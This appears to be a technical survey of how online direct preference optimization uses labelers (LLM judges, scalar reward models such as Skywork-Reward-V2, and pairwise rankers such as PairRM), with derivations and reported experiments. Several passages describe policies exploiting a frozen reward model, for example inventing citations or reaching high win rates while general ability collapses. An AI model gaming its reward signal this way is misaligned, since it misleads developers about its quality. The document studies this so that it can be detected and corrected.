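# Language-model judges and trained reward models as labelers in online preference optimization

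## How an online preference loop uses a labeler

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and the other rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a separate model of human preferences and then train the language model to score well on it.

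Original DPO trains on a fixed dataset of comparisons, while online DPO generates the comparisons during training. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt, a labeler judges which is better, and the policy learns from that judgment before writing more. The labeler, usually another model, is the only source of new information about quality in the loop.

### One pass through the loop

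Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, ran the loop in its barest form, with a large language model as the labeler. They started from a policy that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on example answers. Each training step then had four parts:

1. Draw a prompt from a fixed collection.
2. Sample two responses from the policy as it stands at that step.
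3. Ask the labeler which response is better, which turns the two into a preference pair.
4. Compute the DPO loss on the pair and adjust the policy's weights.

Sampling involves chance, so the two responses differ. A policy asked why bread goes stale might say in one response that the bread dries out and in the other that its starch recrystallizes. If the labeler prefers the starch answer, the update makes answers like it somewhat more likely for similar prompts.

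The responses depend on the policy's weights, but Guo and colleagues treated each labeled pair as fixed data when computing the update. The labeler therefore only has to return a preference, and the update doesn't require access to its internals. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran the same loop with labelers ranging from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak model, to OpenAI's GPT-5 family. It sampled several candidate responses per prompt and sent a chosen subset of pairs to the labeler.

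### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

DPO rests on an assumption about where preferences come from, known as the Bradley-Terry model. Every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a quality $r(x,y)$, a single number that nobody observes directly, and the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

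Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A has quality 2 and B has quality 1, A wins about 73% of comparisons. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding 50 to both qualities does not change the probability. The model cannot represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *RLHF Workflow* that the model may miss some of the complexity of human preference, but they defend it as a useful approximation.

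To get from this model to a training loss, Rafailov and colleagues began with the usual goal of preference training: raise the expected quality of the policy's responses, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. The best possible policy under that goal has a known form:

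$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

It takes the reference model's probability for each response and scales it up or down according to quality. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one and is hopelessly expensive to compute, since it runs over every possible response. Solving for quality gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two qualities for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair, in which $m(y)$ records how much more probable a response has become under the policy than it is under the reference model, on a logarithmic scale:

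$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w) - m(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad m(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The symbols do the following work:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser).
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its current weights $\theta$, writes response $y$. Training changes only this.
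- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model. The difference of the two logarithms, $m(y)$, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point on that response.
- $\beta$ sets the price of moving. With a small $\beta$ the policy has to shift its probabilities a long way to produce the same change in the loss, so it ends up further from the reference.

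Guo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so $m$ is 0 for both responses and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If the policy later gives the preferred response $e^5$ (about 148) times the probability that the reference gives it, and the rejected response $e^{-5}$ times, then $m$ is 5 for the preferred response and −5 for the rejected one. $\beta$ times the difference is then 1, so the implied probability of the observed preference is 73% and the loss falls to about 0.31.

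Each pair's gradient is also scaled by the probability that the policy, treated as a preference model, gives to the wrong order. In the example, this probability falls from 0.5 to 0.27, so the gradient shrinks. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

Some recipes occasionally update the reference model instead of keeping it frozen. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* and found that, on mathematics problems, a frozen reference model made the policy's responses more likely to collapse to very short ones.

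### Fixed data, rounds, and labeling at every step

Developers differ in how often they sample and label responses. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the options with $s$, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the model copy that writes the responses.

When $s$ is infinite, the copy never changes and all the data can exist before training starts. This is offline DPO. The responses may come from the policy's starting point or from quite different models. The dataset survey in *DCRM* (2025) shows that reward models or LLM judges often supply the labels here too. In offline DPO, they finish labeling before the first update.

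An intermediate schedule repeats a cycle of sampling a large batch, labeling it and training on it. Dong and colleagues ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. In each round, the current policy wrote several responses per prompt (the paper gives both eight and sixteen), a trained reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a preference pair. They then ran DPO on all the pairs collected so far, always using the original fine-tuned model as the reference.

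At $s=1$, the policy trains on responses from its latest weights, and the labeler has to run at every step. Guo and colleagues use this schedule.

Data is on-policy when the policy being trained generated it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a looser definition that also includes data from a recent checkpoint. Training is online when a labeler judges new responses as training proceeds. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, call training in rounds only partially online, while the survey by Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, classifies it as online DPO. In this report, online DPO includes training in rounds, because the wider sense is more convenient for comparing labelers.

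The main argument for fresh pairs is that a policy learns little from comparisons between responses it would never write. Training can move a policy far from its starting model. Dong and colleagues cite a training run at Anthropic in which the trained policy's responses were on average more than $e^{25}$ times as probable under that policy as under the starting model. A dataset drawn from the starting model provides almost no information about such responses. Kim and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the number of comparisons needed to come within an error $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ if each batch comes from the updated policy, and with $1/\varepsilon^2$ if all of them come from the starting model. For an error of 0.01, those factors are about 5 and 10,000. The proof assumes a labeler that follows the true preferences exactly, which no real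 labeler does.

Fresh data has consistently helped in experiments, but it is still unclear how fresh the data has to be. Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chat prompts, with the same reward model as labeler, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 model compares responses, with a correction for length. Offline DPO reached 53%, compared with 82% when the data was refreshed every ten updates and 83% when it was refreshed at every update. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, refreshing every ten updates scored 43 and refreshing at every update scored 50, so the claim that the two perform about equally is somewhat generous. Refreshing every five updates closed this gap.

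The labeler may account for part of online DPO's advantage. Guo and colleagues had people compare summaries from online and offline DPO, and the online model won 64% of the comparisons and lost 8%. But offline DPO used human labels on old responses and online DPO used a language model's labels on new ones, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the responses and how much from the labeler. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried to separate these effects by giving both methods the same starting pairs and training the online labeler on those pairs alone. A separate "golden" reward model stood in for true human preference. Offline DPO had an average win rate of 63%. Online DPO's was 41% after one round, 62% after two and 73% after three, but it took 2.67 hours of training, compared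 with 0.92 for offline DPO.

The labeler had no information that the offline policy lacked. Zhang and colleagues argue that a separate model with a single numerical output captures preferences better than a policy that must represent them through the probabilities of whole responses. In their test, the policy could memorize randomly flipped labels, but the separate model could not. I find this plausible as a partial explanation, but the policies were small, and the golden model followed the Bradley-Terry model by construction, which suits a labeler of the same form.

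### Why the labeler is automatic

Nobody can label on-policy pairs in advance, because the responses do not exist until the current policy generates them. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 training steps, or about 256,000 samples, to visibly change a model's behavior. If each sample were one comparison and took a person a minute to label, the labeling would take over 4,000 hours, and the training hardware would sit idle between steps while people read.

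Collecting preferences in rounds makes human labeling possible for developers who can afford it. Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 as projects that collected preferences on successive versions of a model. They judged that open-source developers could not afford this, so they trained a reward model on public preference data to use in place of human labelers.

### What the loss keeps of a verdict

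The labeler affects the DPO loss only by deciding which response is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. Many labelers also produce a score or a probability, which standard DPO discards. It treats a pair with scores 5.1 and 5.0 the same as a pair with scores 9 and 1, although under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of the stated preference is 52% for the first pair and above 99.9% for the second. Other methods use the size of the gap. Kim and colleagues study reward distillation, which trains the policy to reproduce score differences. Zhang and colleagues replaced the binary preference with the labeler's probability on a fixed dataset and raised the average win rate from 63% to 68%.

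In standard DPO, the gap between two responses' scores matters only if developers use it to choose or filter the pairs. One way to do this is to pair the best and worst of several responses. If four responses score 2.1, 1.3, 0.4 and −0.2, this rule trains on the outer two, whose scores imply a 91% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, compared with 71% for the middle two. The developers of *OffSeeker* (2026), a research agent, paired each of the two highest-scoring attempts at a task with each of the two lowest-scoring, and kept only pairs whose scores differed. Such rules remove near-ties, where the label is least reliable. They also favor responses that the labeler overrates, since these are more likely to score highest.

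Oh and colleagues tested a rule that selects pairs using the policy and the reference model instead of a labeler's scores. It picked prompts on which the policy was uncertain and then the pairs with the largest gap in $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The rule gave no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs and made each cycle of labeling and updating about 20 times slower. The experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and they do not show whether pairing the best and worst responses by a labeler's scores helps.

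### Three kinds of labeler

Three kinds of model do most of the labeling in online DPO:

- A scalar reward model reads one prompt and one response and returns one number; developers usually make it by giving a language model a new final layer that outputs a score and fitting it to human comparisons.
- A pairwise ranker reads both responses together and returns which is better; the best known, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters.
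- An LLM judge is a general language model that receives the responses and a written instruction to compare or score them, with no training for that task.

The choice between a language-model judge and a trained reward model depends on agreement, bias, cost and the effect on the trained model. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the labeler picks the response that people preferred. Bias means errors that consistently favor some feature, such as length or position, which a policy can learn to exploit. Cost matters because the labeler runs on every new batch. The effect on the trained model may not follow from the other three. When Zhang and colleagues flipped the starting labels with a probability of 45%, the labeler trained on them was so poor that three rounds of online DPO ended at an average win rate of 11%, compared with 38% for offline DPO on the same corrupted data.

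## Scalar reward models

Developers build a scalar reward model by replacing a language model's final layer, which scores every possible next token, with a linear layer that outputs a single number. Dong and colleagues built theirs from Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. After that model reads a prompt and a response, its last hidden layer holds 4,096 numbers, and the new layer adds them up with learned weights to get the response's score, $r_\theta(x,y)$.

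Training uses pairs that people or other models have already labeled. The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, with the score standing in for the unobserved quality:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the DPO loss with a score in place of $\beta\, m(y)$. Suppose the untrained reward model gives 0.4 to the preferred response and 1.2 to the other. The implied probability of the observed preference is 31%, and the loss is 1.17. Training raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's. Once the scores have swapped, the probability is 69% and the loss is 0.37.

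Only the difference between the scores affects the loss, so training doesn't fix their overall level for a given prompt. Scores are therefore comparable only between responses to the same prompt, which is all that DPO needs. A poem that scores 3 for one prompt isn't necessarily better than a proof that scores 1 for another. To label a batch, developers run the reward model once on each response, then mark the higher-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lower-scoring one as rejected.

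### What follows from scoring each response alone

A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so the scores cannot depend on the order of the responses. Dong and colleagues also trained a model that takes both responses as input, and they had to shuffle the order in its training data to prevent position bias.

Scores also put any number of responses in a single consistent order, but human preferences can form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025), which describes a family of open reward models, reports that cycles typically appear among near-ties, on subjective tasks and where groups of annotators disagree. A scalar reward model still has to rank these responses, and the result can be worse than an average of the conflicting preferences. In the paper's early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences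 tended to learn irrelevant features such as text formatting.

A scalar reward model scores each response in one pass. For 20,000 prompts with eight responses each, that is 160,000 passes, while comparing every possible pair would take 560,000. A knockout tournament would need fewer comparisons, but Dong and colleagues still gave as their first reason for choosing a scalar model that the number of passes grows only linearly with the number of responses.

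Developers can also drop pairs whose scores are close, or subtract a penalty for something they don't want. Dong and colleagues tried subtracting 0.001 for every character, so a response 1,000 characters longer had to score a full point higher to win. *DDO-RM* (2026) points out that a noisy reward model still gives a signal that developers can reuse across many candidate responses.

A wide reward gap doesn't guarantee a better training pair, though. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) used the reward model ArmoRM to build DPO data from six responses per prompt, either by pairing the best response with the worst or by labeling two responses drawn at random. In several cases, the random pairs produced the better policy. The responses came from the model before training, so this is evidence about choosing pairs, not about online DPO specifically.

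Scoring each response alone also has drawbacks. When two solutions to an equation differ in one line, a model that reads both can check that line, but a scalar model has to notice the error without seeing the other solution. This may be why the pairwise model that Dong and colleagues trained on the same data judged 95% of coding and mathematics pairs correctly, compared with 86% for the scalar model. They kept the scalar model despite this gap, and the two were close on chat and safety.

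The other drawback of a scalar reward model is that its standard of quality is fixed in its weights. A developer who wants answers suitable for children can rewrite an LLM judge's instruction, but would have to collect new preference pairs and retrain a reward model. Retraining is unnecessary if the new criterion is countable, like length.

### Reward models in iterative DPO

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, proposed iterative DPO and the pairwise cringe loss. This loss lowers the probability of individual tokens in the rejected response and switches off once the preferred response is clearly more probable. They started from a Llama 7B model fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations and ran DPO on 10,000 human-labeled pairs from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training. The resulting policy wrote four responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. AlpacaFarm's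 reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a preference pair. Then they went back to the fine-tuned model from before DPO and trained it on the old and new pairs together.

The second pass raised DPO's win rate against OpenAI's Davinci-003 from 50.2% to 53.6%, and that of the cringe loss from 52.0% to 54.7%, as judged by a language model. The reward model is the one AlpacaFarm supplies for training on human preferences, so the second pass probably added little human information beyond the original pairs. That would fit the result of Zhang and colleagues, who got gains from a labeler that had seen only data the offline policy had also seen.

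Dong and colleagues trained their reward model on an earlier mix of public preference data plus every other open preference dataset they had collected, including data on code, mathematics and safety. The earlier mix consisted of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, votes from Reddit, a set of summaries, and UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated the responses. In each round, they sampled half the policy's responses at a higher temperature to make them more varied, and dropped pairs whose best and worst responses were identical. After three rounds, the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 31%, compared with 23% for offline DPO and 10% for the fine-tuned model they began with.

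*TPMM-DPO* (2026) ran three rounds on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with UltraRM-13B as the labeler. UltraRM-13B is a Llama 2 model trained on the same four-part mix. The paper flipped a share of the labels to test whether merging the current policy with earlier ones gives a reference model that copes better with noise. UltraRM-13B also graded the finished policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would still have scored well.

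Oh and colleagues labeled pairs at every training step. One of their labelers was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, whose training set has about 2,600 times as many pairs as AlpacaFarm's human-labeled set.

### The policy moves and the reward model doesn't

In all of these loops the reward model stayed frozen while the policy changed. The Bradley-Terry loss constrains a reward model's scores only on responses like those in its training pairs. Other models wrote most of those responses, and each round of DPO moves the policy further from them. For example, if responses with citations were usually the better ones in the training pairs, the policy may start citing sources in every answer, and sooner or later it will cite some that don't exist. If the training pairs contained few invented citations, the reward model had little chance to learn to penalize them.

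*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the problem in statistical terms. A reward model trained on the starting policy's responses has parameters that fit those responses on average. Once the policy changes, those parameters are wrong, and so are the updates the policy receives. Collecting more pairs from the starting policy does not correct this.

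How fast this happens in practice is less clear, and two recent experiments suggest that a frozen labeler can remain reliable for a while. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge-based reward that had been calibrated on answers from four other models. All the tasks had answer keys, so the reward could be checked against the truth on each of the 25,600 answers in a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy did not learn to inflate it.

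*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tracked how well a frozen critic model separated good responses from bad as several policies trained. It measured this by AUC, the probability that a good response gets a higher score than a bad one. AUC showed no significant trend in most runs. In one run it fell from 0.968 to 0.932 as the policy degenerated and the share of responses the policy finished dropped from 36% to 2%. The best cut-off between good and bad still moved in the healthy runs, ranging from 0.33 to 0.64.

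Standard DPO has no cut-off and uses only which response scored higher, so this kind of drift would not harm it. But neither experiment used a reward model fitted to human preferences, and the runs were short. A policy has much more room to exploit a preference between chat responses than an answer key, which settles what counts as correct. In work by Oh and colleagues, policies could reach high win rates according to a weak reward model while their general ability collapsed.

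A developer can watch for this without knowing the true answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores and looking for responses with unusually high scores and little independent support. It also recommends testing the policy with something other than the reward model that trained it, which the *TPMM-DPO* evaluation did not do.

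### Retraining, ensembles and broader data

The most direct remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's new responses. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes a loop in which each round fits the reward model to human preference data, updates the policy against it and samples new response pairs from the updated policy. Those pairs need human labels, the expense that led developers to use automatic labelers. An LLM judge could label them instead, but the reward model would then learn the judge's preferences.

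*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* reweights old labels instead of collecting new ones. A training response that has become four times as probable under the current policy counts four times as much when the reward model is refitted. Refitting after every policy update would be slow, but refitting every few updates was enough to beat the baselines on summarization and chatbot training. These experiments used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The method needs the probability of each training response under the starting policy, which is a problem for public datasets whose responses come from dozens of models. Reweighting also cannot add responses that nobody sampled, so after a shift as large as the $e^{25}$ in Anthropic's run, there may be very little relevant data left.

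*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the policy and the reward model in turn, with two policy updates and one reward-model update per round. It trains the reward model on a mix of pairs that the original reward model labeled and comparisons between the policy's responses before and after an update. Training on either source alone gave a worse policy. The paper's explanation is that the old pairs keep the reward model from forgetting what it had learned, while the comparisons follow the policy's improvement. This is plausible, but the old pairs also preserve the original reward model's labeling errors.

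A developer can also label with an ensemble of several reward models. Models fitted to different data should disagree more often on unfamiliar responses, and the developer can drop the pairs on which they disagree. Liu and colleagues ran a related test, though on existing public pairs and not fresh output from a policy. They used reward models to choose which pairs to keep with their original labels, then had people check the kept labels. Two older models from the Skywork series got 69% and 72% agreement separately and 71% together. Two newer models, one trained largely on LLM labels and the other only on labels that people had verified, got 78% and 84% separately and 86% together. Combining models helped modestly in the second case and not at all in the first, and the quality of each model mattered far more than the number of models.

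The remaining remedy is to train the reward model on responses from many models, so that fewer of the policy's responses are unfamiliar. Adding more public data is not enough. When Liu and colleagues pooled nearly all the popular open preference datasets, their reward model averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. In another test, they added 12 million unfiltered pairs to a small starting set and saw almost no improvement.

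### How Skywork-Reward-V2 was built

Liu and colleagues concluded that the labels were the bottleneck. The models are conventional Llama 3 and Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with a scalar output and the plain Bradley-Terry loss, but their training data is unusual. Skywork AI, the company behind the series, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Over 99% of the 40 million contain prompts or responses that language models wrote.

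The curation had two stages. The first covered about a million pairs in eight iterations, and it used people, LLM judges and a reward model together:

1. Language models annotated each pair with the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, and a guideline for judging it.
2. Human annotators labeled a subset. They could use search engines and language models to check facts or run code, but had to make the final decision themselves. These became the "gold" labels.
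3. The developers trained a reward model on pairs that LLM judges had labeled, the "silver" labels, and tested it on the gold ones.
4. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar unlabeled pairs. For pairs it got right they retrieved fewer, depending on its confidence: four at 60% and one at 90%.
5. LLM judges labeled the retrieved pairs. The prompt for each pair included up to eight similar gold pairs as examples. Each judge answered several times, and the developers combined the answers first within each judge and then across judges.

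The judges included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and several open models, and later more capable systems such as Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Human labeling was on a smaller scale, with fewer than 20 annotators producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, or around 100,000 in total.

The second stage filtered the tens of millions of remaining pairs without any human input. The developers trained another reward model on the gold labels alone. They kept a pair only if its existing label matched the preference of this gold model and that of either the LLM judges or the best reward model from the first stage. They used the judges only on pairs where the first-stage model disagreed with the label, because judging every pair would have cost too much. About 14 million pairs failed the filter. One experimental version of the model also trained on discarded pairs with their labels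 reversed and did even better on benchmarks, which suggests that many of the public labels were backwards.

The human examples made the LLM judges much more useful. Liu and colleagues checked each way of labeling against the gold labels:

| Labeling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| LLM judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
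| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The people who made the gold labels had help from language models, so the comparison probably favors methods that use both people and language models. However, the trained reward models also scored higher with human guidance. Filtering one batch of extra data with LLM judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, within the noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Over eight iterations, the pipeline reached about 74 without human guidance and 79 with it.

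A reward model like this one is partly distilled from LLM judges, which labeled the silver pairs and helped filter the rest. A mistake the judges make consistently can therefore pass into the reward model unless the gold labels correct it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version still averages about 86 on the seven benchmarks, the same as the whole panel of judges voting together.

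## Pairwise rankers such as PairRM

The pairwise ranker PairRM grew out of LLM-Blender, a system that sends a prompt to several language models and merges their best answers. Jiang, Ren and Lin (*LLM-BLENDER*, 2023) built a small ranker called PairRanker to rank answers from eleven models. They released PairRM in November 2023, with the same design but new training data.

### How PairRM scores a pair

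The prompt, the first response and the second response go into one sequence, with a special marker in front of each. DeBERTa-v3-large, a Microsoft model that reads text but doesn't generate it, processes the sequence. It accounts for nearly all of PairRM's 0.4 billion parameters. Every word can influence how the model represents every other word, so its representation of a claim in one response can depend on what the other response has in its place. Scoring then takes three steps:

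1. The encoder produces a vector at each marker, which stands for the text that follows it.
2. The ranker joins the prompt's vector to each response's vector and passes both results through the same five-layer network.
3. The network returns one score per response, $s_A$ and $s_B$. The difference, $s_A - s_B$, measures the ranker's confidence that A is better.

Unlike a scalar reward model's score, $s_A$ belongs to the pair. If A faces C instead of B, it gets a different score.

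Jiang and colleagues trained PairRanker with binary cross-entropy, which pushes the better response's score up and the worse one's down:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(s_w) - \log\big(1 - \sigma(s_l)\big)$$

The paper's formula omits the second term of the loss. Without that term, the ranker could reduce the loss by raising every score. Training took two days on a single graphics card.

PairRM accepts up to 1,224 tokens of prompt and 412 tokens of each response, 2,048 in total. The response limit matters in online DPO because 412 tokens is only about 300 English words and policies tend to write longer answers as training goes on.

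### Who labeled the training data

PairRanker's labels came from BARTScore, an automatic metric that uses a language model to measure how well two texts match. Each prompt had a reference answer, and whichever of two candidates matched it more closely was labeled the better one. GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote about 93% of the reference answers, so PairRanker mostly learned to prefer answers that resembled theirs.

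PairRM's model card, from LLM-Blender, lists six public training datasets and describes them all as human preferences. But the ratings in at least one of them, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so PairRM is partly distilled from a language-model judge, as Skywork-Reward-V2 is. The name of another, "synthetic-instruct-gptj-pairwise", suggests machine-generated comparisons. The other four contain human judgments of summaries, answers based on web research, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots.

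### What a ranker gains by reading both responses

Jiang and colleagues argue that scoring responses separately works when they differ a lot in quality, but capable models usually produce answers of similar quality. Two short answers that differ by a few words may still differ greatly in how helpful or harmful they are.

PairRanker's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with ChatGPT's rankings of the eleven answers, compared with 0.41 for SummaReranker, an older model that reads the prompt with one answer at a time. The difference was larger for short texts. In choosing among candidate translations from Chinese to English, PairRanker improved the standard quality score by 6.1% and SummaReranker by 0.6%.

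SummaReranker also had a different training objective, so reading both answers may not explain the whole difference. The experiment by Dong and colleagues is stronger evidence because its pairwise and scalar models learned from the same data, and the pairwise model did better on code and mathematics.

PairRM's agreement with people is high for its size. On human comparisons of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark, LLM-Blender reports 59% agreement for PairRM, 56% for UltraRM-13B and 64% for GPT-4. UltraRM-13B has over 30 times as many parameters as PairRM. Random guessing gets 34%, presumably because ties count as a third outcome. On a second set of comparisons, covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the three models agreed with people 85%, 84% and 89% of the time.

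### Order effects and cycles

Reading both responses together has two drawbacks. The first is that the verdict can depend on which response comes first, because the encoder uses each word's position. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order of the candidates in PairRanker's training pairs, after which its verdict was the same in both orders more than 90% of the time. For up to one pair in ten, the label still depends on the order. The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders and average the results, as developers also do with prompted LLM judges.

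The second drawback is that the preferences can be intransitive, meaning they can form cycles. A scalar reward model cannot produce cycles because it gives each response a single score, but PairRM computes the difference for each pair separately. For example, if A is more accurate than B, B is more complete than C, and C answers the question more directly than A, a ranker that responds to whichever of these differences stands out in each pair will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

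Whether a cycle in PairRM's preferences is a fault depends on its cause. Human preferences can be circular, and *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) presents PairRM's ability to represent such preferences as an advantage over Bradley-Terry models. But a cycle can also come from noise or order effects, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which kind it is.

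### From comparisons to a preference pair

A developer with several responses has to turn the comparisons into a ranking before choosing a preference pair. Comparing every pair of $n$ responses takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or $n(n-1)$ passes if each pair is run in both orders. Four responses need six comparisons, or twelve passes.

Suppose the ranker compares each pair of four responses in both orders. C leads A by 0.8 when C comes first, but A leads C by 0.2 when A comes first, so C leads by 0.3 on average. The table shows invented averages for every pair. A positive number means the response in the row beats the one in the column.

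| | vs. A | vs. B | vs. C | vs. D | Sum | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | +0.4 | −0.3 | +1.5 | +1.6 | 2 |
| **B** | −0.4 | – | +1.1 | +0.6 | +1.3 | 2 |
| **C** | +0.3 | −1.1 | – | +1.2 | +0.4 | 2 |
| **D** | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.2 | – | −3.3 | 0 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while D loses to all three. If the ranker had compared A and C only with A listed first, A would have won and there would have been no cycle.

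Jiang and colleagues tested three ways to pick the best response:

- Adding up the score differences, which they call MaxLogits, picks A. It worked best in their tests.
- Counting wins, which they call MaxWins, leaves A, B and C tied.
- A single bubble-sort pass puts the responses in random order, compares the first two, and has the winner face the next response until none are left. It takes only $n-1$ comparisons.

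In the example, the bubble-sort winner is whichever of A, B and C comes last in the starting order. With the order A, B, C, D, A beats B, C beats A, and C beats D, so C wins. The order B, C, A, D makes A the winner, and the order C, A, B, D makes B the winner.

A bubble-sort pass also finds only the best response. DPO needs the worst one too, which takes a second pass that keeps the loser of each comparison. For four responses, two passes take up to six comparisons, the same as comparing every pair. Two passes save comparisons only with larger sets, such as sixteen responses, which need at most 30 comparisons instead of 120. The loss in quality seems small. When Jiang and colleagues reranked summaries, a single pass improved the word overlap with reference summaries by 6.1%, compared with 6.4% for MaxLogits.

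Each way of choosing a best and a worst response discards the cycle. Training on all the pairs would also lose it, because the DPO loss assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which cannot represent a cycle. The three pairs would push the policy in opposing directions, and their combined loss is lowest when $m$, the change in log-probability from the reference model, is equal for A, B and C.

### Snorkel's model and SPPO

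The data company Snorkel AI released an early demonstration of PairRM as a labeler in 2024. Snorkel started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and used only the prompts from UltraFeedback. In each of three rounds, the current policy generated five responses to each prompt in a subset of 20,000, PairRM ranked them, and DPO trained on the top and bottom responses. Each round started from the previous round's policy.

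The resulting model, Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, had a win rate of 30.2% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 14.7% for the original model. Snorkel reported that this was the best result at the time for a model built on an open-source base. It also acknowledged that the benchmark's GPT-4 evaluator favors long answers and that PairRM might too.

Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) used the same starting model, prompts and number of responses, but changed the loss. PairRM's relative score $s$ for a pair becomes a win probability, $\sigma(s)$, and each response gets an estimated win rate $\hat P(y)$, the average of its probabilities against the policy's five samples. The policy then trains on the responses with the highest and lowest average scores, with this loss for each:

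$$\Big(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\,\big(\hat P(y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big)^2$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. A response that wins half its comparisons has a target of zero, so its probability should not change. The experiments used $\eta = 1000$, so a response with a win rate of 0.8 has a target of 300 and should become $e^{300}$ times as probable. One pass over the data is unlikely to get near that, so in practice the win rate mostly controls how strongly training raises or lowers each response's probability.

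*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* also reran iterative DPO and tested IPO, a variant that replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss. The table gives results after three rounds. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

| Policy | Win rate, length-corrected | Win rate | Average length (characters) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
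| Mistral 7B before training | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 | 41.9% |
| Snorkel's iterative DPO | 26.4% | 30.2% | 2,736 | 36.8% |
| Iterative DPO, rerun | 22.3% | 23.4% | 2,189 | 32.3% |
| Iterative IPO | 20.1% | 22.5% | 2,760 | 37.5% |
| SPPO | 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 | 42.7% |

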